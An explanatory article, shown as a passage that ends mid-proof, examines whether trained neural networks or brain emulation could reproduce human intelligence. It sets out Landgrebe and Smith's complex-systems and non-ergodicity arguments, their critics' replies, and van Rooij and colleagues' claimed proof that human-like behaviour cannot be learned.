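# Whether neural networks or brain simulation can reproduce human intelligence

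## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, including tasks that are new to it. One of the two main proposals for building it is to train a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings, on examples of what people write and do. The language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are trained this way. The other proposal is to copy the brain into a computer, cell by cell, and run the copy. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue on mathematical grounds that one or both of these routes must fail. Others answer that the brain is a physical system, so a good enough simulation of it would do what the brain does.

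The arguments draw on neuroscience, machine learning, physics and the theory of computation. Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by "impossible".

### Neurons and neural networks

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A typical neuron has many branches called dendrites, which receive signals from other neurons, and one long fibre called the axon, which carries the neuron's own signal away. Each arriving signal slightly raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. These changes add up but fade within some hundredths of a second, so their timing matters as well as their number. If the voltage rises past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and a pulse called a spike, which lasts about a thousandth of a second, runs down the axon.

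A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so most of the information lies in their timing and frequency. The axon ends at a synapse, a junction with the next neuron, where the spike triggers the release of chemicals that cross a tiny gap and slightly change the next cell's voltage. Some synapses make the next neuron more likely to fire, and others less likely. Their strength changes with experience, and neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns through these changes. Other chemicals called neuromodulators, such as dopamine, alter how whole populations of neurons respond.

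An artificial neural network keeps the idea of many simple connected units but drops nearly all the biology. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, which is the counterpart of a synapse's strength, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the total, such as "if negative, output zero", and passes on the resulting number rather than a spike. In a typical network, all units are of the same type, time plays no part in how they work, and the weights stay fixed after training. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains into computers, places such networks at the bottom of its scales for cell types and timing. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, writes in its lay companion, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), that these networks have "very little in common with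 actual brain tissue".

### Training and generalising

A language model starts with random weights, which are then adjusted by training rather than by hand. The model predicts the next word of a text, a program compares the prediction with the actual next word, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over text that developers have often gathered from all over the internet.

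A small error on the training examples proves little, because a big enough network could memorise them. The network has to generalise, meaning that it gives good outputs for inputs that were not in its training examples. If the examples are sums, a network that has stored a table of answers will fail on the first sum missing from the table, while one whose weights carry out addition will not.

Infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner that generalises must favour some rules before it sees the data. This preference is called its inductive bias. The computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. That suits photographs, because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the frame. The bias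 would be worthless on a problem with no structure. More generally, the "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable problem. Whether learning works therefore depends on the problem and on how well the method suits it.

The usual mathematical guarantees also assume that the cases a model is used on come from the same source, in the same proportions, as those it was trained on. A driving system trained on daytime roads and then used at night violates this assumption. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and how well models can handle it is one of the main factual questions in the dispute.

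### Dynamical systems and chaos

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, and gravity determines how they change. The weather's state includes the temperature, pressure, wind and moisture at every point in the atmosphere. A brain's state is harder to list. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention ion concentrations, receptor densities and the pattern of chemical tags on proteins.

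In the 1990s a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Tim van Gelder, proposed that the mind is better understood as a dynamical system than as a computer. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) recounts their model case, the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. As the engine speeds up, weights on a spindle swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. The governor controls the speed without calculating anything. It and the engine continuously act on each other, a relation these writers call coupling.

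Some dynamical systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until long-range prediction fails. If you hang a second pendulum from the end of the first and release them twice from what looks like the same position, the two motions bear no resemblance to each other after a few swings. The system is deterministic, so exactly the same start would give exactly the same motion, but nobody can measure a start exactly. More precise measurement helps little. If the error doubles every second, an instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten seconds.

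Chaos is a much more direct obstacle to predicting what a particular person's brain will do next week than to building a machine that behaves as some healthy brain might. Much about a chaotic system can still be predicted. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between "simulation" and "emulation", which people often use as synonyms. They follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, however it produces them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail, which might stop at spikes and synapses or go down to single molecules.

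Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to pass for the writer. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, however, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it. By this definition, large language models are simulations, and Schons calls them very successful ones.

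How much must a model contain before it counts as an emulation at all? Zanichelli and colleagues' online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets out a minimum:

- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, constrains its wiring.
- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which build up voltage and fire but have no shape.
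- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets the minimum is a candidate, and its accuracy has to be measured separately against the living animal. Even the meaning of "whole brain" is unsettled. The full survey sets the threshold at 90 percent of the neurons, while the online summary sets it at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume. Schons requires a good deal more for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, including neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and die back, cells other than neurons, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Nobody yet knows which of these details matter, and the survey treats that as a question for experiment.

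### Five meanings of "impossible"

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they rely on. Sorting arguments about reproducing human intelligence in general the same way yields five claims that people often conflate.

Human intelligence might be uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it, however much time and memory it had. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that some problems are uncomputable, since no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no program can reproduce human thought either. He relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose holds that people can see that such statements are true, while a machine bound to the system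 cannot. The argument works only if people can do this for every such system, which Simon doubts.

A milder claim is that intelligence is computable but intractable. This means that a program for it exists, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem and soon becomes impractical. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a worry of this sort about what AI researchers call the frame problem. When somebody moves a cup from the table to a shelf, you need to change a few of your beliefs and can keep nearly all the others. Working out which to change is intractable in general, because any belief might bear on any other. Guerzhoy says only that Fodor's worry "may be" an example of this claim, because Fodor did not need to hold that people always solve the problem exactly. Arguments from intractability also tend to rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, roughly that some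 problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this conjecture, but nobody has proved it.

Or the program might exist and run quickly, but no learner could find it from a feasible amount of data. Cryptographic hash functions, which websites use to scramble passwords, behave like this. A laptop can compute one almost instantly, but a learner that had seen millions of inputs with their outputs could only guess at the next output. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of argument when it claims to prove that human behaviour cannot be learned from data. It also uses the word "intractable", but for finding the right program rather than running it.

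A network can also lack the capacity to represent a task, so that no setting of its weights would work and further training would not help. For example, an n-gram model, which chooses each word by looking at a fixed number of preceding words, cannot add arbitrarily long whole numbers because some of the digits it needs fall outside its window. The claim that networks lack capacity has weaker support for modern networks, since the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, even Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who believe AGI is impossible, accept that capacity is not the limiting factor.

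Finally, intelligence might not be computation at all, just as Watt's governor steadies an engine through the physical motion of its metal parts, without calculating anything. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower claim of this type, that a model trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn what the language means.

| If human intelligence is... | does that rule out a trained network? | does that rule out a brain simulation? |
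|---|---|---|
| uncomputable | Yes | Yes, on any ordinary computer |
| computable but intractable | Yes | Yes, since the simulation is also a program |
| tractable but unlearnable from feasible data | Yes | No, if its builders can get the model by measuring brains |
| beyond what networks can represent | Yes, for networks of that kind | No |
| not computation | Yes as a real intelligence, no as an imitation | Yes as a real intelligence, no as an imitation |

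The claim in the row on learning depends on an "if" that may not hold. Builders of brain simulations take the wiring from microscope images, but they must still fit many other settings to recordings of neural activity, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that passive recordings often fail to determine those settings. One could therefore argue that no feasible amount of measurement would be enough either. Landgrebe and Smith make this broader kind of argument against both neural networks and brain simulation, claiming that no model of the brain can be obtained.

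The distinction in the last row is necessary because a process that is not computation may still be easy to compute. For example, a laptop can easily model Watt's governor, but the model steadies only a simulated engine unless someone connects it to a real valve.

A single author may make several of these claims at once. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments that sound like claims about computability or capacity are really about learning. Bender and Koller, for example, made a claim about meaning, but they also predicted that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any model trained purely on text. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums, which counts against the prediction but doesn't affect the claim about meaning.

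### The two positions

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters or starting conditions needed to compute a brain's activity, because a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They are strict materialists, and do not claim that a brain's activity would be uncomputable if someone had the right equations. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. They call language models effective tools, provided that people check the output. Van Rooij and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about machine learning by a different argument. They grant that cognition may well be computation, but object to inferring "feasible in practice" from "possible in principle".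 They think any system that engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Those who think neural networks or brain simulation can reproduce human intelligence start from the premise that the brain is a physical mechanism. In *The Singularity*, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, scientists now see emulating a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", though it is probably a few decades off. Schons, who writes about emulation, allows that language models may also reach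 human-scale intelligence, just by imitating people. Others on this side claim less. Simon defends the view that human intelligence is computational and says that whole brain emulation may be possible. Guerzhoy argues only that nobody has proved that AGI through learning is impossible, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

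## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that no model of the brain can be had

Landgrebe and Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible, however powerful computers become. Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company. Barry Smith is a philosopher best known for applying ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist, to the organisation of biomedical data. In a 2022 review with the same title, the AI researcher Walid Saba called their argument perhaps the strongest anyone has made against AGI, though he did not accept its conclusion. The book's second edition (2025) adds a chapter on the status of physics and keeps the core argument.

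In the foreword they give a short version, which goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

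Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system, and so nobody can build an AGI. They use "emulation" to mean that one thing imitates another's behaviour, which is closer to what brain modellers call simulation. A chatbot that behaved just like a person would count as an emulation in this sense.

Landgrebe and Smith hold that no machine will reach even the general cognitive level of a crow. They had already said the same of bees in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021). They distinguish between things that are impossible with today's technology, things that would break the laws of physics, and things that mathematics rules out, such as a program that decides whether any other program will halt. They put AGI mainly in the last group and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They say that getting around the obstacle would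 require a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus.

### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict with equations and logic. A car is a logic system, and so is the solar system if one considers only gravity. Complex systems have up to seven further properties. Some of the examples below come from their 2021 paper.

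| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | The system's parts, and the variables needed to describe them, change over time | A child learns to walk, and so can behave in ways that need new variables |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways | In a cell, an enzyme moves a phosphate group from a fuel molecule to a protein, and each of the three has its own role |
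| Force overlay | Several fundamental forces, typically all four, act together | Gravity pulls blood towards the feet while electrical forces make the heart contract |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages do not reveal what a single history will do | Patterns of play in a school playground can change at any moment, for any number of reasons |
| Drivenness | An outside supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Sunlight keeps the atmosphere moving |
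| Context dependence | The system's parts and interactions change with its surroundings | Some species behave differently when they move to another habitat |
| Chaos | Tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially | Weather forecasts drift further from the real weather each day |

In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that any one of these properties is enough to make a system complex. By that standard, several bodies attracting each other by gravity count as a complex system, because they can move chaotically and no general formula gives their paths. Yet as the philosopher Jonathan Simon points out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, NASA has collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought them home. It has also hit an asteroid 160 metres wide with a spacecraft travelling at 14,000 miles an hour. A chaotic system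 can therefore be predictable enough for difficult engineering. Simon charitably takes Landgrebe and Smith's claim to be about systems that, like living things, have all seven properties.

The argument may also be circular. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, notes that the book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. If that is the definition, the fourth premise is trivially true, but Landgrebe and Smith then have to prove that the brain is such a system, and listing the seven properties would not do that. Rapaport adds that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on for the theory of complex systems is more hopeful, since it calls such systems "algorithmic" and denies that they are incomprehensible.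 Landgrebe and Smith replied that the textbook means natural processes that follow laws, and that people cannot work out those laws.

The model would have to be what the book calls "synoptic and adequate". In the definitions that Simon quotes, a synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or emulate its behaviour, and a model is adequate if something built from it would meet a given set of requirements. An adequate model can be almost exact, with errors too small to measure, or approximate, with errors that do not matter for the purpose. So the fourth premise amounts to the claim that nobody will ever have a model of the brain good enough for building an AGI, and its truth depends on how much error an AGI could tolerate.

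### Ergodicity and the limits of training data

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth premise mostly with a long review of existing modelling methods, each of which they judge inadequate. In their October 2026 essay, they give the argument a formal core that rests on only one of the seven properties, non-ergodicity.

The definition of an ergodic system starts with all the states the system could be in, a probability for every region of states, and a rule that moves the system forward one step without changing those probabilities. A region is closed if a system that starts inside it never leaves and one that starts outside never enters. The system is ergodic if every closed region has a probability of either 0 or 1. This means the states can't be divided into two regions that both have a nonzero probability and that the system never moves between.

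The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows from this. If you measure some quantity *f* at each step of one history of an ergodic system, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the long-run average settles on the average over all possible states:

(*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)) / *n* → E[*f*] as *n* grows

A process is non-ergodic with respect to *f* if this fails. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with an idealised bottle of water. When the water is at rest, each molecule is equally likely, over a long enough time, to be anywhere in the bottle, so you can learn about all of them by watching one for long enough. They say this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

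To connect this with AI, they turn to the theory of machine learning. Let *f* now be a trained model, and let the loss ℓ measure how wrong its output is for a given input. The empirical risk is the model's average loss on the *n* examples in its training data:

R̂(*f*) = (ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)) / *n*

The true risk is its expected loss on cases drawn from the distribution D that it will meet in use:

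R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from D

Developers care about the true risk but can calculate only the empirical risk. The usual guarantees connect the two only if the training examples also came from D. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails for human intelligence because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. The cases a model encounters in use will therefore always include some that its training distribution did not cover, so even a very small empirical risk guarantees nothing about future performance. In a talk described in USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence*, a page from a Swiss university, Smith said that the training data must vary about as much as the data the system will encounter, and that nobody can assemble such data for the human mind and human language.

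Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example is conversation, in which each remark depends on what came before and the speakers' intentions shift as they talk. In the 2024 reply they point out that after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, and conclude that nobody can obtain the material to train a model on them. But a task can be learnable even if it has a huge number of possible cases. There are far more pairs of twenty-digit numbers than stars in the observable universe, and a child can learn to add any of them after practising on a few hundred sums. For Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion to follow, conversation must also have no compact rules, or none that a learner could find.

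### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith take their worked example of non-ergodicity from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly stakes everything on the toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6.

The average of the two multipliers is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the mean wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5 percent a round.

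After 100 rounds, the mean is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the original stake, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the stake. Someone who started with $1,000 would typically have about $5 left. Only about one player in seven is ahead, since that takes at least 56 heads. More than half of the mean comes from players with at least 71 heads, about one in 62,000, each of whom has multiplied the stake more than a million times. You would almost certainly be unable to infer the mean from watching one player.

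So wealth in this game is non-ergodic, but the game isn't hard to learn. Anyone who writes down the multiplier at each round will soon see that there are only two, and after a thousand rounds will know the chance of heads to within about three percentage points. From that they can calculate the mean, the typical result and the odds of ruin for any number of rounds. They can do this because the multipliers come from the same distribution in every round, even though wealth never settles down.

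What the learner records matters, though. If it memorised which amount of money tends to follow which, what it memorised would soon be useless, because a typical player's wealth halves about every 13 rounds and would fall below any amount in the training data. Here non-ergodicity does cause the distribution shift that Landgrebe and Smith fear, but it doesn't affect a learner whose inductive bias leads it to look for ratios.

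A second example shows that a process can be non-ergodic without any distribution shift. Somebody has two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. They pick one at random and toss it forever. Across many repetitions of this procedure, half of all tosses are heads, but within any single repetition the share of heads approaches either 90 percent or 10 percent, so the process is non-ergodic. It also fails the formal definition of ergodicity. Removing the first toss from a sequence does not change its long-run share of heads, so the sequences with a long-run share of 90 percent form a closed region. The probability of that region is one half, but ergodicity requires it to be 0 or 1.

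But once the coin has been chosen, its later tosses follow the same distribution as its earlier ones. A learner that counts heads for twenty tosses will misidentify the coin less than once in 100,000 tries, and from then on it can predict the tosses as well as anyone could.

Distribution shift can also happen in ergodic systems. A model trained on January temperatures and used in July will do badly even if the weather follows the same pattern every year.

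Landgrebe and Smith anticipate part of this. They write that the gamble "does not generalise to real complex systems", and that success with it does not show that people can model non-ergodic processes as regular, meaning that they have recurrent patterns. The warning is fair, since a conversation is more complex than a coin toss, but it changes the argument. If some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn, then non-ergodicity is not what makes the others hard. The obstacle would have to be that human behaviour has too few recurrent patterns, or that they change faster than a learner can follow. Ergodic theory cannot settle whether either is true; that requires studying the behaviour itself. Landgrebe and Smith grant in their 2021 paper that complex systems contain many patterns that people can model, such as heartbeats and cycles of sleep and waking, though they say these cover only part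 of what such systems do.

The argument also has a logical gap. When the training and deployment distributions differ, developers lose the guarantee that the model will work, but it won't necessarily fail. A network that has really learned addition, for instance, can do longer sums than any it trained on. Only experiments can show how often large models do this with harder material. Landgrebe and Smith reject the test scores usually cited as evidence, because many of the test questions have leaked into training data.

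### Copying a brain and making another one

Simon accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can build an adequate and synoptic model of a fully complex system, and that the brain is such a system, though he notes that neuroscientists still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is. But he thinks the conclusion does not follow, because "emulating a brain" can mean two things.

An AGI only has to be another example of something with human-level intelligence, not a copy of a particular person. A copy would have to make the choices that person would make, including the close ones that a tiny disturbance in the brain could tip either way. Perhaps nobody will ever manage that, which would disappoint people who hope to live on as software. Hurricanes show the same difference. Chaos makes it impossible to predict more than a few hours ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but forecasters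 can build a model hurricane that forms, turns and weakens as hurricanes do, even though it matches no real storm.

Simon points out that the same is true of artificial neural networks. Unless you know a network's exact weights, you cannot build a second network that will always make the same decisions, since a slightly stronger link between two units could change a few decisions and lead to large differences later. Nobody concludes from this that the network is not a computer program.

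He also compares AI to the SP-1200, a sampling drum machine from the 1980s. It could place beats only on a fixed grid, so it could never reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing, but people made music with it. A critic who denied that this was music would have to show that music requires those variations. Likewise, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the features of a brain that nobody can reproduce are the ones that make it intelligent.

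Parts of the book do seem to be about copying individuals. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that understanding how the brain gives rise to the mind would require working "at the level of instances (individual human beings)" rather than types. In another passage, they say that even approximate models of complex systems must fail because their results will "deviate exponentially from reality". That description fits the path of the simulated hurricane, which after a week will be nowhere near the real storm but will still behave like a hurricane.

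Landgrebe and Smith did not address this distinction in their 2024 reply. In their 2026 essay, they remark that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, but a human life is also only one trajectory.

### Coping with an unpredictable world

Simon also finds a second argument in their work, about the world around the brain. People cope with weather, markets and each other, which are all complex systems. If brains were computers, they could do this only by modelling these systems adequately. Nobody can model them adequately, so brains are not computers.

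He replies that people do not cope nearly as well as this suggests. Someone who doesn't know what next month's weather will be packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. People get by on rules of thumb, which computers can also follow. People can't control events as well as a perfect model would allow, so if coping requires that, they can't cope. If coping only means getting by, a machine may not need such a model either.

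Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had not made this argument, and agreed that it was flawed. They even called its first premise false, presumably by mistake, since the premise is only that some complex systems cannot be adequately modelled, which is their own central claim.

The underlying problem remains because Landgrebe and Smith still define intelligence in terms of coping. In the 2026 essay they say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. But people also learn from finite experience and then meet situations it did not include. If every learner failed when new situations were distributed differently from its past experience, people would fail too. Landgrebe and Smith must therefore hold that brains have some other means of dealing with novelty that no program could share, and they cannot establish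 that from the statistics of training data.

The book argues briefly that a program can only ever be a model of a logic system, because whatever a computer runs becomes a process of the computer, which is itself a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses a model with the thing it models. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The patterns can become so intricate that you have to run the program to find out what it will do. He has also argued that neural networks in training show several of the seven properties. Their weights keep changing, training can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never explore the rest, and different layers do different jobs.

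Landgrebe and Smith replied that a logic system can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being one, and they gave ChatGPT as an example. This may be true, but it weakens the third premise, which was about imitating behaviour, because output is behaviour. A machine whose output could match a person's across the whole range of intellectual tasks would meet the definition of AGI, whether or not it was complex in the way a brain is.

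### How good does the model have to be?

Rapaport attacks the fourth premise more directly. He says Landgrebe and Smith promise a proof of mathematical impossibility like that for the halting problem, but the book contains none. Turing assumed that a program that solved the halting problem existed and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead examine the methods people have tried and explain why each falls short. That supports the claim that nobody now knows how to model the brain, but it does not show that nobody could find out. Rapaport notes how often the book refers only to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. When Landgrebe and Smith do argue that future mathematics will not help, they cite the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton might have been just as sure that nothing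 like calculus was coming. Saba, remarking that "never" is a very long time, makes a similar point.

Rapaport's other main objection is that an imperfect model may be enough. Human beings vary a great deal in intelligence, and they sometimes drive badly, miss puns or freeze in emergencies. An AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport goes further and argues that any useful model has to be incomplete, because a mind that tried to take in everything around it would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

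Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that mathematicians can describe only regularities, and that nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt. They added that people have no idea how to produce the emulation they want "at any level of exactness". Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with thinking. They answered that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence, and that its electrical activity has some of the same characteristics.

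Rapaport says that "adequate" means "perfect" for Landgrebe and Smith. Their definition expressly allows harmless errors, but they also write that inexact predictions are "insufficient" for an AGI that is to replace people in complex tasks, so the book gives some support to both readings. If they keep to the definition, they must show that every possible approximation leaves out something an AGI needs. Turbulent blood flow is a weak candidate, because nobody has shown that a person's ability to reason depends on the exact eddies in an artery.

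### Building what nobody can predict

Saba's second objection concerns the third premise, that engineers need a model which predicts the behaviour they want to produce. Saba points out that a program written in the programming language LISP can rewrite itself as it runs. No general method can predict what such programs will do, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem, yet they run on ordinary computers. So people may be unable to model something and still be able to build it.

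The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) agrees that people build things all the time without understanding them. Rapaport mentions steam engines, which engineers built without a complete mathematical analysis. Neural networks are a more important example. Developers of a language model choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and they understand the mathematics of each weight adjustment. But they have no equations that predict what the finished model will say or which problems it will solve, so they find out by testing it. Landgrebe himself has compared the design of deep networks to alchemy, because designers try combinations of data and architecture until something works. He was writing about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which he greatly admires.

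Landgrebe and Smith had already considered this objection in 2021. They wrote that some devices may come from trial and error, but if a device does its job, somebody can always construct a mathematical model of how it works. This is even clearer with neural networks, because a trained network is an algorithm. GPT-3, for instance, is a very long formula with 175 billion parameters.

This is correct, but it uses "model" in a different sense. The third premise is that engineers need a predictive model of the system they want to imitate, here the human neurocognitive system, to build the imitation. The formula inside GPT-3 did not exist until training produced it, so nobody could have used it as a plan, and it is not a theory of the brain. If any working program counts as its own mathematical model, the third premise is true of every program and rules nothing out.

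In the same 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith weaken the premise themselves. They first say that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only with a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. A few pages later, answering two other critics, they say that a machine needs some scheme for testing it, which need not be mathematical. They point out that no mathematical model describes how friction slows a car's or an aircraft's tyres, though manufacturers evidently make tyres that work. If testing is enough for tyres, it is hard to see why it could never be enough for a neural network.

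Without a predictive model, engineers do lose assurance that a system will behave well. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try, and a system that behaved well in all of them may still fail in the next. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten suggests that the book's arguments, read this way, show that formal safety guarantees for intelligent machines are impossible, rather than the machines themselves. Landgrebe and Smith's remaining argument against the machines is their claim about learning, that no finite record of what people do contains enough to produce a system that behaves as people would in situations the record leaves out.

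## The claimed proof that human behaviour cannot be learned from data

Landgrebe and Smith argue that any record of what people do will leave too much out. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even a perfect record would not be enough, because no procedure could turn it into a human-like program in a realistic amount of time. They present this as a theorem about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and call it the Ingenia theorem. They grant that human cognition may be a form of computation, and so accept that a program that behaves like a person could exist, but they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning.

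### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia wants to build an AGI from data, under better conditions than any real engineer has. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias, whereas real developers mostly gather text from the internet and often don't know who wrote it or why. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

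The standard for success is also very low. The finished program only has to choose human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would, and the method only has to produce such a program some of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is infeasible even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

They call the formal version AI-by-Learning. Ingenia gets a size limit *K* and a way to draw samples from a distribution D. The task is to find a program *A*, at most *K* bits long, that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

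Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*), with *s* drawn from Dₙ

The symbols mean the following:

- *s* is a situation, described by a string of *n* zeros and ones, so a larger *n* allows for more complicated situations.
- D is the distribution of pairs of situations and behaviours, and Dₙ is the version of it for situations of length *n*.
- *A*(*s*) is the program's choice of behaviour in situation *s*.
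- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation *s*.
- |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the number of human-like behaviours divided by the number of all behaviours, which is the chance that a random choice is human-like.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program must beat chance.
- δ(*n*) is the probability that learning succeeds at all, since an unlucky sample may mislead the learner.

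Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) must be "non-negligible", meaning that for some fixed number *d* they are at least 1/*n*^*d* once *n* is large. For example, 1/*n*² is non-negligible but 1/2ⁿ is not, and when *n* is 100, the first is one in ten thousand while the second is less than one in 10³⁰. Ingenia can write the program in any language that can express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices.

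### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. Somebody supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, along with a size limit *k*. They promise that one of two things is true:

- In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts *y* from *x* every time.
- In the chance case, no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−δ)), where δ is now a fixed number between 0 and 1.

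The amount added to one half is tiny. If *n* is 10,000 and δ is 0.5, it is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The problem is to say which case holds.

It looks easy, because the two cases could hardly be further apart. But van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. They then show that a fast learner for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

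1. Suppose that such a learner exists, and take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance.
2. Treat each *x* as a "situation" and each *y* as the "behaviour" that goes with it. There are only two possible behaviours and one of them is right, so chance is one half. Set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the learner on samples of these pairs and collect the program it produces.
4. Test that program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
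5. Repeat many times, because the learner may succeed only occasionally, and keep the program with the best score.
6. If the best program clearly beats one half, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

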